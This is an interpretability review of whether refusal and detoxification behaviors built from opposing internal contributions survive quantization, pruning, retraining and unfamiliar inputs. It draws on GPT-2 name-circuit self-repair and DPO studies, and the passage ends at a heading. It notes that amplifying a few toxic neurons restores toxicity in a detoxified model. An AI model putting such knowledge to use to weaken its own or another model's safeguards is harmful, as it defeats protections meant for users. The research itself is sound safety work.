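# Aligned behavior that depends on opposing internal components: does it survive compression, retraining and unfamiliar inputs?

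## How opposing contributions set a model's output, and when their difference is fragile

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers who look inside chat models sometimes find that a trained behavior is the net result of opposing contributions. For example, some parts of the network raise the score of a refusal while others lower it on the same input, and the reply depends on the difference.

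Once a model is trained, engineers often compress it to run on cheaper hardware, other people retrain it for new purposes, and users give it inputs unlike anything in its training data. All three disturb the numbers inside the model. The question is whether they break a behavior more easily when it depends on the difference between large opposing contributions than when its contributions all point the same way.

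Arithmetic gives some reason to expect a small difference between large opposing contributions to be fragile. If you weigh a truck with and without its driver on a scale accurate to one percent, subtracting the readings gives a useless figure for the driver's weight, even though both readings are good. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation. Whether it happens in a language model depends on how the model's errors arise, and the arithmetic below is mostly meant to show what one would have to measure to find out.

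### A running sum that ends in scores

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In each of a stack of layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a group of neurons transforms the information already there. Each attention head and each group of neurons computes a list of numbers of the same length and adds it to the residual stream.

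Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, in this design, the running state at any depth is the token's original encoding plus the output of every layer so far. The outputs of the heads within a layer also add together. The usual formula concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" to mean anything whose output goes into this sum, whether a layer, a single head or a single neuron.

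At the end, the model rescales the running state and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Because multiplication distributes over addition, each token's score is a sum with one term per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Rushing and Nanda call a component's term its direct effect. It excludes the component's indirect effects, which come from changing the inputs to later components.

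Now take a chat model at the first word of its reply to a dangerous request, and compare two candidate tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. Every component pushes the difference between their scores up or down. Let P be the total of the pushes for refusing and N the total of the pushes against. The margin is

m = P − N

and the model favors refusal when m is positive. When P and N are both large and m is small, the opposing components mostly cancel.

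The difference between the two scores is more useful to track than either score alone, because adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) shows that this difference equals the difference between the logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities. A margin of 2 therefore makes the refusing token about 7.4 times as probable as the competing token. The final rescaling divides P and N by the same positive number, so it cannot change the sign of m.

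Refusal involves more than one token, so researchers often measure it along a refusal direction, a direction in the running state whose strength largely determines whether the model refuses. Contributions for and against refusal can be added up along this direction in the same way, as they can for any quantity computed as a fixed weighted sum of the running state.

*FragileFlow* (2026) proves that a decision survives as long as every score moves by less than half the margin, because the margin falls by at most twice the largest shift in any score. With m = 2, the decision stays the same if each score shifts by less than 1. This guarantee holds whatever produced the margin, so cancellation can matter only through the size of the shifts.

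### What people do to a trained model

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision. At 4 bits, each weight (a number learned in training) takes one of sixteen values, and the rounding error is the difference between that value and the original. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or whole layers to make a model smaller. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not reproduce the teacher's internal components, so it may reach the same margin through a different balance of contributions.

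Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with an average or with its output on unrelated text, to see what depended on it.

A flip is a decision that differs between the original model and its altered copy, and churn is the share of decisions that flip. Churn can be high while the overall refusal rate stays the same, if as many decisions flip from refusal to compliance as the reverse.

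Quantization comes closest to a random disturbance, so it best shows how much damage is normal. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations on 11 benchmarks and scored each by retention, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that survives. Most models kept nearly all of it at 4 bits, but the Qwen3 models they tested at 2 bits all kept less than 9%. At 3 bits, retention depended heavily on the rounding method. Llama-3-8B fell from 91.6% retention at 4 bits to 39.3% at 3 bits under plain rounding to the nearest value, but only from 98.1% to 88.5% under SPQR, a more careful method. Model size also mattered, with the smallest Qwen3 model keeping 70.8% at 4 bits and the largest they tested keeping 98.1%.

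The amount of error from 4-bit quantization therefore varies, and it also depends on the input. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, writes quantization as a fixed change to a layer's weights, which the layer multiplies by its input. The error is larger when the input lines up with the weight change. Zhou and colleagues observed this effect when they compared three tasks. Grade-school math problems had the worst signal-to-noise ratio, mainly because the activations on those problems lined up with the rounding error.

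### The error of a difference

Suppose that an alteration multiplies P by (1 + a) and N by (1 + b), where a and b are random, average zero, and have the same standard deviation e. The margin then changes by Pa − Nb. Let r be the correlation between a and b. The rule for the variance of a difference gives

variance of m = e² (P² + N² − 2rPN)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the last term drops out. The two squared errors then add, even though the quantities themselves are subtracted, so as N grows, the margin shrinks and its error grows.

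When P = 10 and N = 8, with independent errors of 10% on each side, the margin is 2. Its variance is 0.01 × (100 + 64) = 1.64, so its standard deviation is 1.28. The margin is therefore 1.56 standard deviations above zero, and if the errors are normally distributed, it changes sign about 6% of the time. If P = 2 and N = 0, the margin is still 2, but the standard deviation is 0.2, so a sign change would require an error of ten standard deviations. Every row of the following table starts from a margin of 2 and an error of 10% on each contribution.

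| Contributions | How the errors relate | Condition number | Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of a sign change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 2, N = 0 | one side only | 1 | 0.20 | practically none |
| P = 10, N = 8 | independent | 9 | 1.28 | about 6% |
| P = 10, N = 8 | exactly opposed (r = −1) | 9 | 1.80 | about 13% |
| P = 10, N = 8 | half shared (r = 0.5) | 9 | 0.92 | about 1.5% |
| P = 10, N = 8 | fully shared (r = 1) | 9 | 0.20 | practically none |
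| 100 pushes of 0.1 for, 80 pushes of 0.1 against | all independent | 9 | 0.13 | practically none |

The condition number in the table measures how heavy the cancellation is:

condition number = (P + N) / |P − N|

It equals 1 when all contributions share a sign and grows without limit as the two sides approach each other. Johnson (2019), in *Notes on the accuracy of naive summation*, a set of course notes from MIT, derives the same ratio as the factor that magnifies rounding errors when a computer adds up a list of numbers. Its meaning here is a worst case. If neither side is ever off by more than a fraction e, the margin is off by at most e times the condition number, as a fraction of itself. With a condition number of 9, errors that never exceed 10% can eat at most 90% of the margin: P falls to 9, N rises to 8.8, and 0.2 is left. The sign can change only once errors pass one ninth, about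 11%. (The 6% in the table comes from the tail of the bell curve, where single errors are larger than their typical size.)

The four lower rows with P = 10 and N = 8 and the row of small pushes all have the same condition number, but their chances of a sign change range from 13% to zero. A high condition number therefore makes fragility possible but does not guarantee it. Whether the output is fragile also depends on whether the two sides share their errors and how many parts the contributions come from.

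### Shared errors

If a disturbance scales both sides by the same factor, it scales the margin by that factor too, so the margin never changes sign, however heavy the cancellation. For example, multiplying 10 and 8 by 0.9 reduces the margin from 2 to 1.8. The outcome therefore depends entirely on r, which has different causes in different settings.

*Diff4Diff* (2026) studies image generators that combine two branches as a weighted difference, s times one minus (s − 1) times the other. For s = 5 the weights are 5 and −4, the same proportion as 10 and 8. By the paper's formula, if each branch has rounding errors with variance v, the combination's error has variance 41v when those errors are independent and only v when they are fully shared. The errors are shared when the two branches hold nearly the same values, because both then round to the same grid point. The paper's formula for the correlation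 between the errors gives about 0.58 when the branches typically differ by a tenth of a rounding step, and close to zero at half a step. There is no reason to expect two attention heads with different weights to stay that close, so shared rounding errors probably do little to protect opposing components in a language model.

Components that respond to other components are a more promising source of shared error. Rushing and Nanda describe a toy case in which one component adds x to a score and a later component responds to the first by adding −0.7x, for a net 0.3x. The condition number is 1.7 / 0.3, or about 5.7. If the first output is 10% too large, the second also grows by 10%, so the net effect is only 10% too large. The two components share every error except those in the second component's own weights. If a researcher ablates the first component, the second one's contribution disappears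 too, so the score drops by 0.3x instead of x. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one.

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this arrangement in a real but small four-layer model. One head in the first layer adds a pattern to the running state, and six heads two layers later remove about 90% of it. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what those six heads received, the removal mostly stopped, so the six heads were responding to that output. The first head's contributions to the final scores were negatively correlated with the matching contributions of the six, at −0.72.

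Elhage and colleagues had suspected such "memory management", in which some parts clear space in the running state for later use. This complicates measurements of cancellation, because a tally of direct effects will show large opposing contributions, and so a high condition number, even where the model is only clearing space and its parts are not favoring different answers. A count of opposing contributions therefore needs a check that both sides depend on the question being asked. Dao and colleagues made that check by feeding the first head unrelated text, and found that its apparent contribution to the answer did not change.

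Both sides can also inherit the same error from earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues tracked the error in the running state from layer to layer and found that each block multiplies the error it inherits by some gain and then adds its own. In most layers, the inherited part was larger. The middle layers kept amplifying it in small Qwen3 models, but mostly passed it on or damped it slightly in larger ones. The simple model above, in which each side picks up its own error, is therefore incomplete, because late components on both sides respond to the same disturbed state. If they respond alike, r is positive and the errors offset. If one side grows while the other shrinks, r is negative and the errors cancel less well than independent errors would.

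*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) works out that second possibility for networks with subtraction built in. Differential attention computes two attention patterns and subtracts λ times one from the other, with λ starting at 0.8. The paper's formula for its sensitivity to a small change in the input has the same form as the variance above, but replaces r with the cosine of the angle between the two patterns' responses. If both patterns are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, the sensitivity of the difference ranges from 0.2 times that of a single pattern when they respond alike to 1.8 times when they respond oppositely.

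The paper argues that training favors opposite responses in the two attention patterns, because subtracting one from the other sharpens the result only where they disagree. In experiments on image models, deliberate attacks generally succeeded at least as often against this subtractive attention as against ordinary attention. The gap was widest on datasets with few categories and narrow on ImageNet. Stacking several subtractive layers reversed the effect for small disturbances but not for large ones. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of the formula, but the attackers chose the worst disturbance they could find, whereas rounding errors are not selected to do harm. Designers also built the subtraction into these models, rather than finding it in a trained network.

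The rounding method can make errors depend on one another. GPTQ, a common method, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and, as Xu explains, adjusts the columns not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. The errors are therefore designed to offset each other, at least on the sample text that guides the adjustment. Repeated rounding can instead make errors build up. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) finds that in models that carry a state forward and round it again at every step, errors from rounding to the nearest value mostly reinforce one another. Rounding up or down at random removes this reinforcement on average, but it can introduce larger new errors, and the practical benefit was mixed.

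### A few large blocks or many small parts

Suppose the totals stay at 10 and 8, but 100 components contribute 0.1 each to P and 80 contribute 0.1 each to N. With independent errors of 10%, each component is off by about 0.01. The standard deviation of the summed errors grows with the square root of the number of components, so the margin's standard deviation is 0.01 × √180, or about 0.13. That is a tenth of the standard deviation for two blocks, and less than the 0.2 for a single unopposed contribution of 2. Johnson makes the same point about long sums on a computer, where the guaranteed bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of terms but the typical error grows only with its square root.

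Cancellation between a few large blocks is therefore riskier than cancellation among many small parts, as long as the small parts' errors are largely independent. If the errors of components on the same side have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because the components take in the same disturbed state, the standard deviation triples to about 0.42. A sign change would still be very rare at that level, but as the correlation approaches 1, the 180 parts behave like the two blocks again and the chance of a sign change returns to 6%.

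### Other ways for a behavior to break

Cancellation is one of at least four sources of fragility that can each cause a safeguard to weaken after compression or retraining.

A thin margin can be fragile even without opposition. If P = 0.5 and N = 0, an error proportional to P is no threat. But alterations also produce errors unrelated to the size of P, from components that normally contribute nothing to this choice. If this background error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 2 changes sign about three times in 100,000, and a margin of 0.5 about one time in six. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that a Qwen model's original margin on multiple-choice questions predicted which correct answers would turn wrong after rewording with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate estimate, based on how the margin responds to small changes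 halfway through the network, scored 0.683. Heavy cancellation also tends to leave a thin margin, so the two explanations overlap unless the data are first sorted by margin.

Even without opposing components, rounding can erase a fine-tuned behavior if the weight changes behind it are small enough. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change is lost. The erasure is rarely complete, because a weight that moved from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses a boundary and its rounded value jumps a full step, from 0.5 to 0.6. Across very many weights, these jumps can preserve the average change while adding noise to it. When a behavior does vanish this way, the rounded fine-tuned model behaves like a rounded copy of the model before fine-tuning.

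The last is a single mechanism with no backup. If one head supplies all of P = 2, deleting it brings the margin to zero, even though the condition number is 1, its lowest possible value. If twenty heads supply 0.1 each, deleting one leaves a margin of 1.9. Under cancellation, deletion does damage because the margin is small relative to P. With P = 10 and N = 8, losing a fifth of P brings the margin to zero, even if many components supply the rest. Without opposition, all of P must be lost before the margin reaches zero. Ablation can distinguish the two cases, provided the researcher ablates components on both sides. Removing part of N should strengthen the behavior if there is real opposition and have no effect if there is none.

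### What would count as evidence

A fair test compares decisions that had the same margin in the original model and went through the same alteration, to see whether those with a higher condition number flip more often. If they do, cancellation adds fragility of its own. If flips depend only on the margin, thin margins are the better explanation, and opposition matters at most as one way that margins become thin. The quantized reward models examined later are directly relevant, because researchers measured how their flips depend on the margin.

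A stronger test would weaken both sides by the same amount, say from 10 and 8 to 4 and 2, which keeps the margin at 2 but lowers the condition number from 9 to 3. With independent 10% errors, the standard deviation drops from 1.28 to 0.45, and flips should almost stop. If they continue at the same rate, the cancellation was not causing them.

Short of that, three kinds of measurement help. Cancellation is less likely to be the cause if errors on the two sides rise and fall together, or if the contributions come from many small parts with unrelated errors. The third measurement is the direction of flips. Random errors in the difference should cause churn near the decision boundary, with some refusals becoming compliance and some compliance becoming refusals, whereas erased training and the loss of a single mechanism each shift decisions in one direction.

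A fall in the refusal rate after compression, on its own, counts for none of these explanations over the others. All four predict it.

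## Name prediction in GPT-2: opposing heads and self-repair

The best-studied case of opposing components comes from a small grammar task. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They have found individual heads that make the right name more likely and others that make it less likely, and have removed heads on one side to see how those on the other side change. These findings make the task useful here, although it has nothing to do with safety.

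### Heads for and against the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the task to 26 attention heads. They measured performance as the right name's score minus the repeated name's score, the margin m of the previous section. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference at which Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. The right name outscored the repeated name in 99.3% of the sentences.

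An attention head "attends" to the earlier tokens it draws on most. In this task, early heads detect that John has occurred twice, and middle-layer heads use that to steer later heads away from John. Three late heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to Mary and raise the score of the name they attend to. They are labeled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the layer number first and the head number second.

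To find the heads that act directly on the scores, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution with what it would have been in a sentence with three unrelated names. The margin dropped when they did this to a name mover and rose when they did it to heads 10.7 and 11.10. These two negative heads also attend to the right name but lower its score. Removing part of N therefore strengthens the behavior, which meets the test for real opposition described earlier.

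### What happens without the name movers

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The margin fell by only 5%. It would have fallen much further if nothing else had changed, because most of the push for Mary would have gone while the two negative heads kept pushing against it.

Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, compensated for the loss by taking over much of the copying. The negative heads also compensated by pushing down less than before. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) compared every later head's contribution before and after removing name movers, and attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads.

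Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own sentences. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. (Researchers have looked for backups of this kind behind refusal too, in a chat model discussed later.)

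### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues worked out why the opposition weakens when the name movers fail. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does what they call copy suppression, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be one that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the place where that word occurred.
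3. The head lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

The second step makes the opposition adjustable, because the head's attention depends on what the running state already predicts. This dependence is visible in the head's weights. For about 96% of the vocabulary, when the state predicts a token, the head attends most to that same token. For about 85%, the token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except attend to predicted tokens and lower their scores, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

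In the name task, the name movers predict Mary, and head 10.7 attends to Mary because of that prediction and lowers Mary's score. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress. The name movers' output also draws the backup heads' attention away from the names, so when that output disappears, the backup heads attend to the names more and copy them.

This account is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output and found that the part that directly predicts the name explains only some of the negative heads' response and almost none of the backup heads' response. Some other part of the output must control the backup heads, but the researchers did not identify it.

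### Fixed and adjusting opposition

With P = 10 and N = 8 as before, damage that removes 30% of P lowers it to 7. If N is fixed, the margin becomes 7 − 8 = −1 and the decision flips. If N stays at 0.8 times P, it falls to 5.6 and the margin is 7 − 5.6 = 1.4. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign, as with any error that both sides share.

This does not protect against faults in the opposing component itself. If that component's output is scaled by (1 + b), the margin becomes P × (1 − 0.8 × (1 + b)), which is negative when b exceeds 25%. If b varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10%, that threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

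| P = 10, N = 8 | N fixed | N always 0.8 of P |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 9 | 9 |
| Margin after losing 30% of P | −1 | 1.4 |
| Loss of P that brings the margin to zero | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of a sign change with independent 10% errors in each component | about 6% | about 0.6% |

The condition number is the same in both columns, so a researcher cannot use it to distinguish the two kinds of opposition and has to disturb one side and measure the other.

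In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in small steps instead of deleting the heads. They moved it from its normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to the value it would have if the two names were exchanged. A backup component that switches on after a failure should show no response at first and then a sudden jump, while the response of a component that opposes the signal in proportion should change linearly with the signal.

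Of the ten later heads in the published circuit that the change could reach, seven responded linearly, all in the opposite direction to the name movers. The largest rise was in head 10.7, whose contribution to the margin increased by about 0.89 between the normal signal and the neutral one. The next largest, in a backup head, was 0.13. The responses were linear only within the range of signals that the model produces naturally, and most leveled off beyond it.

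Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases a response that the intact model already has. Gong and colleagues instead describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail, although they report that the backups contribute 0.57 before any removal. The difference matters for compression because rounding usually weakens a component only a little. A proportional response would offset part of that small loss, but a switch that needs a large failure would not.

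The adjustment in GPT-2 also misses some faults. Heads in the same layer all receive the same running state, so head 10.7 cannot respond to a fault in name mover 10.0. Head 11.10 can, because it is one layer later. It also compensates for failures in head 10.7, so errors in the opposition itself get some correction. McDougall and colleagues point out that once 10.7 has lowered a word's score, less of the prediction is left for 11.10 to suppress, so 11.10 tends to suppress more if 10.7 fails.

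### The same pattern in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar responses in a model with 7 billion parameters, about sixty times as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

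They also found that late groups of neurons normally lower the score of the model's top answer, which they call erasure. When an earlier layer stops promoting that answer, these neurons lower its score less. Both effects were strongest after ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. After early ablations the response came mostly from attention layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it was reduced erasure.

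A toy model in the same paper shows why removal experiments can mislead here. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component's response to x. If f always equals −x, then x is useless, because the output is zero with or without it. If f is zero while x is intact and replaces x when it is missing, then x is fully backed up. Deleting x doesn't change the output in either case.

Ahmad and colleagues extended the evidence to four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. When each model judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal from those neurons and measured the responses of 81 later units, mostly neurons, whose weights connect them to words for truth or falsehood. The response had a reliable slope in 68 units, and in 52 of those it moved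 in the opposite direction to the signal. A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, for example, opposed the verdict in the intact model, stopped opposing it as the signal weakened, and supported it once the signal reversed far enough.

Before chat training, these models responded the same way, so chat training did not create the opposition. The proportion of opposing units is probably not typical of the whole network, because the researchers chose the units by their vocabulary.

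A tally of negative contributions would be much weaker evidence. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that thousands of components push down every token in every context. A word that narrowly lost received the same balance of negative and positive contributions as one that was never in contention, so most of the negative total is not specific to any particular answer. The step-by-step method avoids this problem by testing whether a component's push changes with the signal it supposedly opposes.

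### Measuring the repair

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several model families, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If no other component responds, the score also changes by −0.5 and self-repair is zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

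Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. It was almost absent on some tokens and exceeded the original loss on others, so that the correct token's score rose after the researchers removed a head that had been supporting it. For some heads, they found no clear relation between the size of the removed contribution and the change in the score. An average like 70% is therefore a poor guide to any single decision, where self-repair may be much weaker.

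Some of the repair involves no other component. It comes from the final rescaling, which divides the running state by a number S that grows with the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains is magnified. Rushing and Nanda give the result as

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

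If the score is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce the whole repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Rescaling cannot reverse a changed decision, though, because it never changes the sign of the margin. A study that measures repair by the score of one token will therefore overstate how well a model's choices survive. The share of repair that rescaling explains also depends on the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged signals instead of deleting heads and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

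Only a few neurons account for the reduced erasure on any one token, but which neurons these are depends on the text. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the most helpful neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth of a head's contribution by itself. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. It would therefore be hard to choose a few repairing neurons to leave uncompressed in order to protect a behavior.

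### Why models compensate for damage they never met in training

Nobody removes attention heads from a model in normal use, so it is odd that models cope well with their removal. Wang and colleagues guessed that the reason was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without it. Dropout may therefore strengthen self-repair, but it is not necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training updates might occasionally break components by accident, which would encourage robustness in the same way.

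Self-repair seems more likely to be a side effect of components that are useful for other reasons. Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a head that weakens strong predictions can reduce the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head may also correct crude copying by earlier layers, since a word that has appeared once is often, but not always, about to appear again. Both explanations could hold even if the model had never lost a head, and either would produce opposition that weakens when the prediction weakens.

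Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, iterative inference, in which the running state is a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had done it. As support, they note that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and also in this task when given the state from before the name movers. However, some basic heads, such as those that track the previous token, do not seem to have replacements, so the idea fits the end of the name circuit better than the chain of heads leading up to it.

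Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on this task. The margin rose to 6.3 after one pass through the data and 26.8 after a hundred. The negative heads grew stronger along with the name movers, though training should have weakened them if they merely got in the way. Both would grow together if the negative heads suppressed predictions in proportion to how strong those predictions are. At least in this case, fine-tuning did not upset the balance between the two sets of heads.

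### Compression

Ablation removes a few components and leaves the rest intact to respond, whereas compression also changes the components that respond. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on the name task. It mainly studies Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes trained on the same text, and divides the response to damage into weaker suppression, changes in all other components, and rescaling.

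The first test used ablation to remove 0.5 points of the margin supporting the right name from each model. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, ended about 0.05 above where it began. The largest, with 12 billion, lost about 0.38 of the 0.5. Rounding the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits gave a similar pattern: 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, the share rose from 41% to 98%.

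One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release when other heads are damaged. In the smallest Pythia model, the suppressing heads take away about 1.1 points, a quarter of the final margin. In the largest, they take away 0.2, or 5%. In this comparison, the model with the most opposition best withstood damage to the heads being opposed. If opposition made a behavior brittle, one would expect the reverse, but the result makes sense given that the suppressing heads adjust to the damage.

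The larger models still had protective responses. When Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 responding heads in the largest model from adjusting after an ablation, the margin fell by a further 0.30, although the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.07. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and canceled most of the benefit.

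Large models can still compress better than small ones overall. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3 model they tested kept far more of its accuracy at 4 bits than the smallest. Gupta and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they measured what fraction of a given amount of damage gets through, and a large model can pass on a bigger fraction of a much smaller amount. The name decision was also in little danger, since all six Pythia models began with average margins of about 4 to 5 and a typical decision would survive losing the full 0.5.

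The cancellation was also mild. If only the suppressing heads count as opposition, the figures above give condition numbers of about 1.5 for the smallest Pythia model and 1.1 for the largest, compared with 9 in the worked example. Name prediction is therefore useful evidence of how opposing heads respond to each other, but it tells us little about what happens when two large contributions nearly cancel.

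Gupta and colleagues left the suppressing heads uncompressed throughout. An error in the strength of those heads would probably do little harm at these levels, since a 10% error in a 1.1-point effect is 0.11 points and the margin is more than 4. An error in where they attend could matter more, because the adjustment depends on their attending to the word the model is about to predict. No experiment here shows how well this attention pattern survives rounding.

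Pruning hints at what happens when the heads that respond to damage are damaged too. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the non-suppressing heads. When that half included many of the main name-copying heads, the rest of the network still repaired some of the loss, though less in larger models. When they chose the half at random, repair was around zero. Random pruning removed fewer of the important heads, so there was less to repair, but it also removed many of the heads that might have done the repairing.

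## Toxicity reduced by preference training: small shifts that mostly cancel

In the name task, a handful of strong attention heads oppose each other. Training a model to write less toxic text instead shifts a very large number of neurons slightly, almost half of them in the wrong direction. The improvement is what remains after most of these shifts cancel.

### Direct preference optimization and the toxic neurons

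Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected replies, and q₊ and q₋ are the frozen copy's. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, often 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

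Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. Each training pair contained an ordinary and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of its output from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.208.

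To explain the drop, Lee and colleagues looked at single neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the running state. It then multiplies its value vector, a fixed list of weights, by the activation and adds the result to the running state. They also trained a toxicity probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the running state that best separates toxic comments from ordinary ones. Some neurons have value vectors that point along this direction and raise the scores of swear words.

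DPO barely changed those value vectors. Every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. But many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the running state, which made the toxic neurons less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons rather than removing them. When they amplified seven of these neurons in the detoxified model, toxicity returned to 0.458.

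That experiment shows that the toxic neurons still work, but not that DPO lowered toxicity by reducing their activations, because a strongly amplified toxic neuron would produce toxic text whether or not DPO worked that way.

### A test on four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, tested the explanation on GPT-2 Medium, and in a 2025 revision they added Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They first measured how far DPO moved each neuron's contribution along the probe's direction:

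projection change = (activation × value vector before DPO − activation × value vector after DPO) · toxicity direction

A positive result means that the neuron's contribution to toxicity fell. The change is 0.1 for a neuron that went from 0.5 to 0.4, and also for one that went from −0.4 to −0.5, which already opposed toxicity and now opposes it more.

Their second method, activation patching, runs the original model but replaces chosen neurons' activations with their values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through the toxic neurons, patching them alone should bring toxicity close to the DPO level. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, while patching the toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's reduction. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction.

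The toxic neurons accounted for little of the drop in toxicity even in GPT-2 Medium, the model for which this explanation was first proposed. Patching 128 of them lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.404, a fifth of DPO's reduction, and switching them off completely lowered it no further. Only 36 of the 128 had positive activations that DPO could have reduced.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in activation throughout the network. Value vectors again kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of all neurons moved against toxicity and the others moved toward it.

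### The four groups

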